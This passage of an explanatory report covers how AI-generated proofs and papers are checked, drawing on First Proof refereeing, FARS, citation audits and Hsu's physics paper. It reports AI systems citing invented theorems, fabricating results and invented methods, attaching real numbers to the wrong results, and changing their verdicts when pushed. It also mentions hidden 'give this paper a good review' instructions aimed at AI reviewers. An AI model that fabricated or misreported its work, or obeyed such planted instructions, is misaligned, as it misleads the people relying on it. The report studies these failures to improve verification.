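Nguyen also classified the problems. The development log records fixes but not who proposed them, and the session transcripts had been lost by the time of the audit, so the attribution of fixes relies largely on Nguyen's memory. A second classification agreed on the level of human help for 12 of the 15 problems, but it was not done by an independent person. Nguyen acknowledges these limits and notes that the record contains no case where the supervisor's intuition was wrong. Since Nguyen stepped in only when Claude was stuck, the project cannot show how often a physicist's advice would have misled Claude.

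*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, varied both the model and the instructions, though on a different task. AI agents measured the thermal properties of simulated materials by fitting a simulator to data. In some tasks the simulator lacked a physical effect, such as a glued joint inside the sample. In one example, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity 12% too low. For each property, agents had to state a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value.

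When physics was missing, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the truth 99% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, although all three had the same instructions and tools. On a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses, Astra did about 20 times better than Opus. Asking models for wider ranges did not help. Describing a suitable strategy improved scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but the ranges contained the truth hardly more often. Opus improved more than tenfold at its highest reasoning setting, but used at least 13 times as much reasoning.

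These results count against a general claim that supervision matters more than capability, although no expert stepped in partway through the tasks as Nguyen did. They also suggest that newer models are better at noticing when their tools misrepresent the physics. Fable named the missing effect in 89% of runs, Astra in 66% and Opus in 35%. Some effects remained hard to identify, such as heat loss through the sides of the sample, which Astra named in only one of 33 runs.

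## Mathematicians who refereed AI proofs

Nguyen and Bovy could compare their new programs with older ones, but a proof of a new theorem has no reference version. Mathematicians therefore rely on referees, specialists who read the argument and look for false or missing steps. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can write such proofs. The organisers published the referees' reports on the solutions, so the project also provides evidence about the referees.

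### A first batch that nobody graded

In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published. Anyone could work on them for a week before the solutions came out. The organisers had tried the problems on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and *First Proof* (2026) comments on the best answers. They did not grade the solutions that other people posted, but mathematicians discussed these on a message board. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. They also could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

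OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. The company at first believed that the model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) lists five other proofs that the company still thought had a high chance of being correct. For some problems, OpenAI staff had picked the best of several attempts. This can raise the quality of the proofs, but more attempts also mean more chances that the best-looking proof is wrong.

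Another system, Aletheia, wrote two solutions to problem 7, one of which was valid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error in the other as "highly concealed". That solution also assumed that certain groups are linear, which is false in general but which specialists take for granted in this problem. An AI checker could easily object to that assumption and miss the real error. Before testing their checker, the researchers therefore stated the convention, which a referee would have had to know already, and removed a second argument that depended on the faulty one.

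### Blind refereeing in June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. *Nature* called it the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to work on a problem and check the results.

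Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements, which the editors then combined into a verdict.

The referees knew that AI had written the solutions, so the test cannot show whether they would have been less careful with a human author's work. In some comments, they also compared a solution with the human proof, which a referee of a new theorem would not have.

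Referees could give a proof one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. When referees were unsure whether an error called for minor or major revisions, the editors asked them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge correcting it. The revisions were minor if the referee was so confident in that correction that nobody would need to review it, and major if someone would have to check the new argument.

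ChatGPT's solution to problem 2 credited the wrong mathematician with the first smooth version of a construction. Anyone could fix that from the referees' comments, so the solution needed only minor revisions. The harness ProofCouncil took a correct approach to problem 10, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the solution. The two referees who gave a recommendation both called for major revisions.

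A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The table includes only nine solutions from ProofCouncil. *ProofCouncil* (2026) explains that repeated errors in the system's connection to OpenAI's models left it without an answer to problem 6. Timeouts also disrupted Momus's run, so its result is a poor measure of what the system could do.

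A solution could pass even if a journal would not publish it. The editors had told referees to grade a correct, comprehensible proof no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, reusing his labels, and never cited it. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this.

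### How often the referees agreed

The published summaries include the individual referees' recommendations for 24 of the 39 solutions. For 22 of those, every referee who gave a recommendation chose the same grade. Two referees assigning grades at random, in the same proportions as the final verdicts, would have agreed about 35% of the time.

The two disagreements did not affect whether a solution passed. One referee considered ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions to the wording. The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it, but they agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

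The referees may have disagreed more about the other 15 solutions, for which the summaries do not give every referee's grade. All three referees did agree that two of these solutions, both to problem 6, were correct and complete proofs.

The referees may also have found it easier to agree than in ordinary refereeing. They were in the same building and could talk to one another, and at least five of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which made them easy to reject.

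High agreement does not prove that the referees were right, since two experts can overlook the same error. The organisers planted no errors, so nobody can calculate the referees' detection rate.

The grades also included no option for a referee who could not tell whether a solution was correct. One referee rated a solution to problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". In a separate blind evaluation of solutions to the first batch, *RMA* (2026) instructed experts to report uncertainty instead of guessing.

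### The hardest step

Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to explain routine parts of an argument in great detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. In one proof, the AI explained that $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 covered easy material at length, but had only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the crucial step. A referee who checked a random sample of lines from such a solution would find that most of them were correct.

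According to the summaries, at least seven of the 22 failed solutions justified a decisive step by citing sources that did not support it. The sources were generally real, unlike the fabricated references that have appeared in journals. Three examples, all from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, required different amounts of knowledge to detect.

Problem 4 was to prove that one four-dimensional box can be stretched over another, without enlarging the area of any surface inside it, only if the boxes' side lengths satisfy certain inequalities. ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and trivially deduced the answer from it. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had also set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. The answer does follow from the invented theorem, so someone who checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong. Looking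 up Proposition 9.1 exposes the false citation, and all three referees noticed it. ProofCouncil, which mainly used the same model, made some progress on the problem and clearly stated that it had not solved it.

Problem 5 required closer reading of the source. The task was to determine whether a system that changes randomly over time has at most one invariant measure, a probability distribution over its states that stays the same as time passes. ChatGPT's argument needed a property to hold from every starting state, but the result it cited guarantees the property only from *almost* every starting state, which allows exceptions with total probability zero.

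An untouched coin on a table shows why the exceptions matter. One invariant measure gives heads a probability of 1, and another gives tails a probability of 1. Suppose someone claims that the coin will never show a side to which the heads measure gives zero probability. The claim is true if the coin starts on heads and false if it starts on tails. The heads measure gives a tails start zero probability, so under that measure the claim is true from almost every starting state. But the tails measure gives this exception a probability of 1, so it could not exist if the claim held from every starting state.

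ChatGPT reached the correct conclusion, but its proof was wrong. ProofCouncil proved the same conclusion with a new argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless. Comparing ChatGPT's answer with the known answer would therefore have missed the error. Researchers sometimes use such comparisons because they are quick. For example, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model graded a system's results this way, and acknowledges that the grades are not reviews of the proofs.

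Problem 3 involved coins that each come up 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The question was which values of $p$ guarantee, whatever the weights, that the weighted total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$:

$$\Pr\left[\sum_i w_i v_i\ge p\right]\ge p$$

Most values of $p$ above 1/3 are easy to rule out. With two equally weighted coins and $p=0.6$, both coins must come up 1, which has probability only 0.36. With three equally weighted coins and $p=0.4$, at least two must come up 1, which has probability 0.352. The same calculations rule out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

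The inequality is difficult to prove for values of $p$ up to 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, using a connection to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and only partly solved. ChatGPT claimed to have proved it for $p$ up to 1/3. Its argument depended on two lemmas (intermediate results) that do not appear in the sources it cited. The referees pointed out that a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would be a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the older conjecture.

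A non-specialist could have discovered that the lemmas were missing from the sources, but only someone who knew the field could see that the first lemma would be extremely hard to prove, so the solution could not easily be repaired. The referees constructed a counterexample to a similar lemma that the UCLA harness used. ProofCouncil's solution, which proved the inequality only for particular fractions such as 1/4 and 1/5, passed their review.

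### The cost of checking

ChatGPT generated those three faulty solutions for $10, $11 and $16. Eight referees then had to find what was wrong with them, with three each on problems 4 and 5 and two on problem 3.

If grading took up the whole two-day meeting, the 30 referees spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution. The organisers gave the referees modest research funding but did not publish the amount. At an assumed $50 an hour and eight hours a day, the referees' time would be worth $24,000, more than two and a half times the $9,116 it cost to generate all 39 solutions with the four systems. Per solution, the referees' time would be worth about 50 times the cost of running ChatGPT.

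This estimate leaves out the editors' time and any work on repairs. Even so, checking took much less time than some of the human authors had needed to find a proof. The people who set problem 5 took four to five weeks to solve it, while its referees had two days to check four solutions.

The same rate gives an estimate for OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Refereeing one solution to each of the other 216 or so would take about 330 working days. It would take longer if OpenAI's proofs were harder to read than First Proof's, which were limited to 12 pages.

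### Newer models in October

First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026, and about 30 referees again met for two days. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) separates the scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so that a badly written proof can still receive full credit for correctness. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Systems could avoid a negative score by declining to answer.

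| System | Main model or models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem. In June, ProofCouncil had passed six problems and OpenAI's model had passed five, though ProofCouncil lost a chance at a seventh because of the connection errors. The June problems were different, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress. Humanize was the only entrant built on a model that anyone can download, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

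Siege declined five problems, so the referees had five fewer proofs to read. However, only three of the five proofs it submitted were correct, compared with seven of Astra's ten. In this small sample, declining problems did not make Siege's submitted proofs more reliable than Astra's.

Running OpenAI's model on all ten problems cost $36, down from $117 in June, according to First Proof's announcement (2026), but the referees' time did not get cheaper. With the same assumptions about pay and hours, and at most 45 solutions to grade, checking a solution cost about 150 times as much as generating one with Astra.

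Citations had improved substantially, but referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions still received negative average scores for exposition. Like the lung program that pathologists seldom needed to correct, ProofCouncil now seldom makes errors. Someone who accepted all ten of its proofs would have been wrong once, and the poor writing makes the faulty proof harder to find.

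### An objection to a formula that was not in the proof

The problems in First Proof already had human solutions, but no human had proved the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which the company announced on 1 August 2026. An unreleased model produced the proofs and then translated the results into Lean.

An early review of Chapter 6 reported that the proof had a condition the wrong way round. A revised version of the review withdrew that objection, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

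The chapter is about games in which two players, who may share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, win or lose together. It shows how quickly their chance of winning every round falls when they play $n$ rounds at once. One part of the proof selects rounds one at a time. Let $D$ be the set of rounds selected so far, $W_D$ the event that the players win all of them, and $\overline{W_i}$ the event that they lose round $i$. The condition in question is

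$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D}\Pr(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D)>\delta$$

If the players have won every selected round, their chance of losing a remaining round is, on average, greater than $\delta$. So at least one of those rounds has a losing chance above $\delta$. Adding that round to $D$ multiplies the chance of winning all the selected rounds by less than $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, twenty such steps reduce that chance to below $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

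The bar over $W_i$ means "not". Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed the chance of losing into the chance of winning. Players who always win would satisfy the altered condition, and adding more rounds would not reduce their chance of winning. The reviewer's objection to the altered formula was therefore reasonable, but OpenAI's formula had included the bar.

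Checking the original page would have prevented this false alarm. A specialist might also have suspected the extracted text, because the altered argument fails so obviously. AI reviewers that receive extracted text could make the same mistake, so anyone who relays their objections should first check the formula against the typeset version.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of Chapter 6's theorem in 2016, is the kind of specialist a journal might have asked to referee the chapter. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that the chapter dwelt on "boilerplate" and introduced its main new idea deep in the text, without emphasis. He wrote that he would normally be suspicious of a paper like this, but presumed that the proof was correct, partly because of the reported Lean version. First Proof's referees had seen the same style in proofs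 that failed. A hard step covered too quickly is therefore a good place to start checking, but weak evidence that the proof is wrong.

Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still would not know why the approach made sense or what else it could prove.

Across 18 assessments of the ten chapters, Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed error in a main result. This is limited evidence that the results are correct, because three chapters, including Chapter 6, had only one assessment each, and some reviewers focused on the writing or the structure of the argument. One reviewer of Chapter 1 independently recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, but did not claim to have rederived all the estimates behind the theorem.

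One reviewer of Chapter 8 asked for minor revisions and the other for major revisions, because several analytic steps were too compressed to check fully. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", a category that First Proof's four grades did not include. The next reader can see from this classification which steps still need checking, but could not from an average of the two recommendations.

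Later research can support a result without anyone rereading the original proof. Chapter 7 gives OpenAI's proof that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably approximate the closest vector problem within a factor of $n^{1/400}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The problem asks for the point on a regular grid nearest to a given point. A later paper by Song rules out much looser approximations, up to a factor of nearly $n^{1/8}$. If Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it, even if OpenAI's own argument contains a mistake.

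## AI-written papers before reviewers and in journals

First Proof's referees spent two days in the same building and could consult one another. Most journals and conferences send a paper to a few volunteers, who read it alone and seldom repeat the experiments. These reviewers rely heavily on the text, which AI systems are good at making convincing.

### Papers by FARS, with their source files

The automated system FARS had written 166 papers about AI by the end of its first public run, at about $1,120 each (Tang, Sun and colleagues, *FARS*, June 2026). AI agents chose the topics, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the papers. They saved their code, logs and raw results, so reviewers could compare each paper with the work behind it.

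Tang and colleagues chose 88 reviewers from 583 applicants. Most were doctoral students, and all had reviewed papers before. In March and April 2026, 55 of them produced 282 valid reviews, covering 140 of the papers. They used the rating scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, on which 6 out of 10 is the threshold for acceptance. They were instructed not to penalise a paper for being short or for reporting a negative result. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote *FARS*.

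The average rating was 3.17, and no reviewer gave a paper more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviews. About 15% of the ratings for those 95 papers were 6s, so if reviewers had given out 6s at random, about one paper would have received a 6 from every reviewer. The actual reviewers did roughly agree on quality, since the highest and lowest ratings were at most one step apart for three quarters of the papers. But a single favourable review was poor evidence that a second reviewer would accept the paper.

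Reviewers scored the papers higher for presentation (2.46 out of 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). In 93% of the reviews they criticised the experiments, often for using too few datasets.

The reviewers also had to check each paper's claims against its source files. They recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, which covered 39 of the 140 papers. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the problems reviewers described, including those they did not consider violations, into eight categories. The table shows six of these categories, and its last column is an interpretation of where a reviewer could have found each problem.

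| Problem | Reviews describing it | Reviews that also recorded a violation | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 | The paper, or the logs if the system left out unfavourable runs |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 | The paper |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 | The code |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 | The logs and raw results |
| Nonexistent references | 16 | 13 | A literature search |
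| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 | The paper |

A careful reader could find a contradiction between a paper's abstract and its results, but would have little chance of noticing an invented method if the paper described it consistently. The code shows whether the system ever used the method. FARS was supposed to prevent some of these problems by checking its references and comparing its numbers with the saved results before finishing a paper.

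No group of reviewers read the papers without the files, so the study cannot show how many more problems the files helped reviewers find. The reviewers' detection rate is also unknown, as in First Proof.

Reviewers recorded violations in 44% of the reviews with a rating of 0 but 2% of those with a rating of 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers, but a reviewer who discovers fabricated results will naturally give a low rating, and one who misses them may give a high rating. One paper that they present as representative received ratings of 6, 6 and 4. Only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its source files, so at least one reviewer gave it a 6 without recording any such concern.

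### Real numbers in the wrong place

A false number in a paper may be a real result from a different experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examines this problem in 135 papers from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine AI agents each wrote a follow-up paper to each of 15 recent scientific studies. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 21 of the papers on research integrity. Typical failures were small mismatches, such as a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

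The researchers tried to trace 211 reported results to the agents' files. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 were in the files, but only as values for a different result, and six were not there at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong result.

One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of how closely a result matches its target) of 0.9992 for the agent's new method. The number was in the files, but it came from the baseline, the method used for comparison. A reviewer who searched the files for 0.9992 would find it labeled "final_fid" and might stop there. The value would also look reasonable, because it came from a closely related calculation. If the agent had invented the number, the search might have found nothing, or only an unrelated figure. To catch the misattribution,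 the reviewer would have to check which run produced the number.

The agents could still have invented some of the 47 numbers. Their files contained so many numbers that when the researchers slightly altered reported values, about 88% of the altered values also matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something by coincidence, and the researchers would have classified it as coming from the wrong source. For example, one paper's figure of 1.57 for the overhead of a quantum computation matched only a recorded time of 1.57 seconds. Examples like the fidelity value are better evidence of misattribution than the overall percentage.

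The researchers also built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results files. It accepts a number only if the labels match well enough, and match better than they do for slightly altered values of that number. The table compares the checker with a simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same extracts from the files as the human annotators.

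| Method | Unsupported numbers rejected | Supported numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 6% | 0% |
| Label checker | 87% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% |

These percentages count any number a method did not accept as rejected. Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn against using their checker this way, because most of the numbers it could not confirm were correct. They suggest letting the checker confirm what it can, then using a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers people should examine first. Of the 52 numbers that both the checker and Opus accepted, 51 were correct.

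The newest agents did much better than the others. The one that used GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. Astra was also the judge, but Claude Opus 5.5 likewise rated OpenAI's agents highest when it regraded 30 of the papers. The two judges differed more on how many papers passed, with Opus passing 12 of the 30 and Astra passing six.

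A judge may also check too few numbers. The agent that used Opus 5.5 did well on the benchmark's tests of whether numbers came from the right source, but each paper had only two or three such tests. The label checker could confirm 14% of that agent's numbers and 76% of Astra's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus reported its main results correctly and the rest less carefully, though they have not confirmed this.

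### Fabricated references in medical papers

A reference to a nonexistent paper should be easier to catch than a misattributed number, because a reader only has to look it up. *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers*, a letter by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues in *The Lancet* (May 2026), describes a search for such references. Their program scanned 2,471,758 papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The program found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, Bove (2026) reported in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*.

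Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate of papers with fabricated references as one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold, although the program found no fabricated references in more than 99% of the 2026 papers.

Not every fabricated reference comes from AI. The audit could not determine the causes, and the researchers also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, according to Practical Neurology. Topaz told Bove that the rise became much steeper in 2024, soon after AI tools came into wider use. The timing makes AI a likely cause of much of the increase, but it does not show how any particular reference got into a paper.

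The true number is probably higher. The audit covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, so it would have missed any fabricated reference without one. The researchers checked how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed.

Topaz began the audit after an AI tool he was using to polish a paper added a fabricated source, which the journal noticed before publication. Most of the affected papers in the audit contained only one or two fabricated references, which makes spot checks unreliable. If one of a paper's 40 references is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. Retraction Watch also reported on an editorial, co-written by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the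 wrong journal or authors.

Topaz and colleagues recommend having a program check every reference when an author submits a paper. This check would only confirm that the cited papers exist, so it would have missed the error in First Proof, where ChatGPT cited a real paper for an invented theorem.

### A flawed test in Physics Letters B

Reviewers can check a theoretical paper's references and calculations and still miss that its method answers the wrong question. The main criticism of a paper by the physicist Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University, which *Physics Letters B* accepted in 2025, was that it had this flaw. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu explains that he got the idea for a new line of research from GPT-5 when he asked it about one of his older papers. He developed the idea using separate models to generate and verify each step, and called the resulting paper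 perhaps the first published theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI.

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) examines whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. In a nonlinear theory, unlike the standard one, the equation that governs a system depends on the system's current state. Relativity allows observers to disagree about which of two distant events came first, so a theory's predictions must not depend on that order.

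GPT-5 proposed testing this with the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes when time moves forward at one place but not yet at others. Moving time forward at $x$ and then at a distant point $y$ should give the same state as doing so in the opposite order:

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}|\Psi\rangle=\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}|\Psi\rangle$$

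Here $|\Psi\rangle$ is the quantum state, and each $\delta/\delta\sigma$ describes the effect of a small step forward in time at one point.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued that this test distinguishes the wrong property. In a local theory, what happens at each point depends only on quantities at that point. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) compares how the test treats different theories:

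| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The results depend only on whether the theory is local, so the test doesn't measure the effect of nonlinearity. Oppenheim says that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the real conflict between nonlinear theories and relativity 35 years earlier.

Their argument depends on entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of particles whose spins are always opposite when measured. In one nonlinear theory, the equation for Bob's particle contains the extra term $\lambda\langle Z\rangle Z$, where $Z$ represents the particle's spin, $\langle Z\rangle$ is its average value and $\lambda$ is a constant. Before anyone measures, up (+1) and down (−1) are equally likely, so the average is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice then finds her particle is up, Bob's must be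 down, so the average becomes −1 and the term no longer vanishes. Her measurement has immediately changed the equation for Bob's particle, however far away he is. The proposed test does not include such measurements, so it cannot detect this effect.

Hsu's paper says that the local nonlinear theory passes the test only if operations at distant points do not interfere with one another, and argues that nonlinear evolution would break this condition. Oppenheim considers that argument unjustified. In a reply below Oppenheim's essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed out that the test rejects a nonlinear model whose creators believe it escapes the earlier objections. He wrote that the new conditions might therefore be "more powerful than you think". Oppenheim's paper maintains that Gisin and Polchinski's argument already applies to that model.

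Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the local nonlinear theory passes the test and is compatible with relativity in the sense Hsu was testing, even though it can allow faster-than-light signals. Diósi therefore rejects Hsu's conclusion about this theory, whereas Oppenheim accepts the conclusion but not the reasoning. A November 2026 paper, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, describes an argument like Hsu's as rebutted.

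The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who had called Hsu's question a valid unsolved problem, objected that earlier work by Torre and Varadarajan casts doubt on the equation itself. Hsu replied that their result concerned large changes rather than the small steps in his test. Kajuri then asked Varadarajan, who said the small steps were the problem. Hsu acknowledged he needed to read their paper more carefully, but suggested a version of the test might still work.

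Even Oppenheim missed the main problem at first. He initially complained in his essay that the paper answered an old question, and added the more serious objection after "closer inspection". A referee could likewise have followed the calculations without asking whether the test suited the question.

Referees who read the paper's acknowledgements had little reason to examine GPT-5's idea with special care. According to the acknowledgements, Hsu used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", but in a separate account he credited GPT-5 with the main idea. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop* (Woit, 2025), a blog post about the case, noted this difference. Hsu was otherwise open about his methods, and Oppenheim praised him for it.

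### AI reviewers and reviewers' time

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper. None found the flaw in the test until he directed them to it, and GPT-5.1 then called his objection "exactly the right one". Gemini had called the paper a breakthrough but withdrew that assessment when he pointed out the earlier research. Like Claude's concessions to Schwartz, such agreement is weak evidence that an objection is correct. Oppenheim's tests were informal, and newer models may do better.

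Tang and colleagues also had an AI reviewer rate 165 of the FARS papers. Its average rating was 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers, so an editor who saw only the AI's average might think the typical paper was close to acceptance. The AI was not more lenient in every respect, though. It rated only 1.8% of the papers 6 or higher, while 11.4% reached that level with human reviewers.

Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer by placing instructions in a paper. A human reader may overlook these, especially if they are hidden, but a language model may obey them. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* quotes one in its headline and reports that such instructions have appeared in published papers. An editor can search for known phrases, but a paper's ordinary claims can also mislead an AI reviewer, as Gemini's first response to Hsu's paper suggests.

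Many human reviewers now also use AI. Reviewers disclosed using a language model for 210 of the 282 FARS reviews, mostly to summarise papers or polish their own writing. A reviewer who relies on a summary can make an omission error if the model leaves out a detail that contradicts the paper's main claim.

Reviewers have reason to seek help because submissions to large publishers are growing and a shrinking share of researchers accept invitations to review. FARS wrote its 166 papers in just over 17 days. The reviewers then had 23 days, but 33 of the 88 recruits submitted nothing and 26 papers received no review. Tang and colleagues obtained a little over half of the 498 reviews needed for three per paper. The reviewers had applied as volunteers, so a journal that received the same papers unexpectedly might have struggled more.

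Cost may not limit the number of papers. Kong and colleagues note that an earlier system, The AI Scientist, produced them for about $15 each. Research can also pile up before anyone writes a paper. In a survey by Google and MIT, nearly half of researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Faster peer review would not clear that backlog, because someone still has to do the experiments.

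### AI and the incentives to publish

Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argues that AI is making scientific publishing slower and worse. Others reply that the underlying problem is a system that rewards researchers for publishing as many papers as possible. In a comment on Peter Woit's blog, someone named Sabine made a similar argument about theoretical physics. She expected AI to flood journals with the kind of speculative models physicists had been producing for decades, and hoped this would finally force journals to stop publishing them. Woit saw no reason to expect journals to change and feared the flood would finish off the field.

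The record of fabricated references supports parts of both views. Incentives to publish are unlikely to have become ten times stronger between 2023 and early 2026, so they cannot easily explain the increase by themselves. AI has made text easier to produce and more convincing, which better explains the timing. But authors can still look up references before submitting them, and they have had little reason to fear the consequences of not doing so. According to Bove, publishers had left 98.4% of the affected papers unretracted by the time of the audit.

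The two explanations suggest different remedies. Automatic reference checks would catch many careless errors even if researchers still faced the same pressure to publish. They would do little about papers like most of those from FARS, whose main weakness was that their experiments did not establish much. Oppenheim argues that researchers should publish fewer papers and journals should have higher standards. That would save reviewers' time whether people or AI systems wrote the papers, but universities and funders would also have to stop rewarding researchers for how many papers they publish.

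## Proofs checked by computer, and what people must still read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge openly said he had not yet mastered large parts of it. A referee who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 working years. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

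### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author first writes an unambiguous statement. For example, "the square of an even number is even" becomes "for every natural number $n$, if $n=k+k$ for some $k$, then $n\cdot n=m+m$ for some $m$". The author then supplies a chain of permitted steps. Here the proof can choose $m=k\cdot n$ and continue:

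$$n\cdot n=(k+k)\cdot n=k\cdot n+k\cdot n$$

The first step replaces $n$ with $k+k$, and the second uses the distributive law, which is already proved in Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks each step against Lean's rules. If the proof had used $m=k\cdot k$, the kernel would have rejected it, because $k\cdot k+k\cdot k$ is usually not $n\cdot n$. The kernel would also reject a proof that depended on a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

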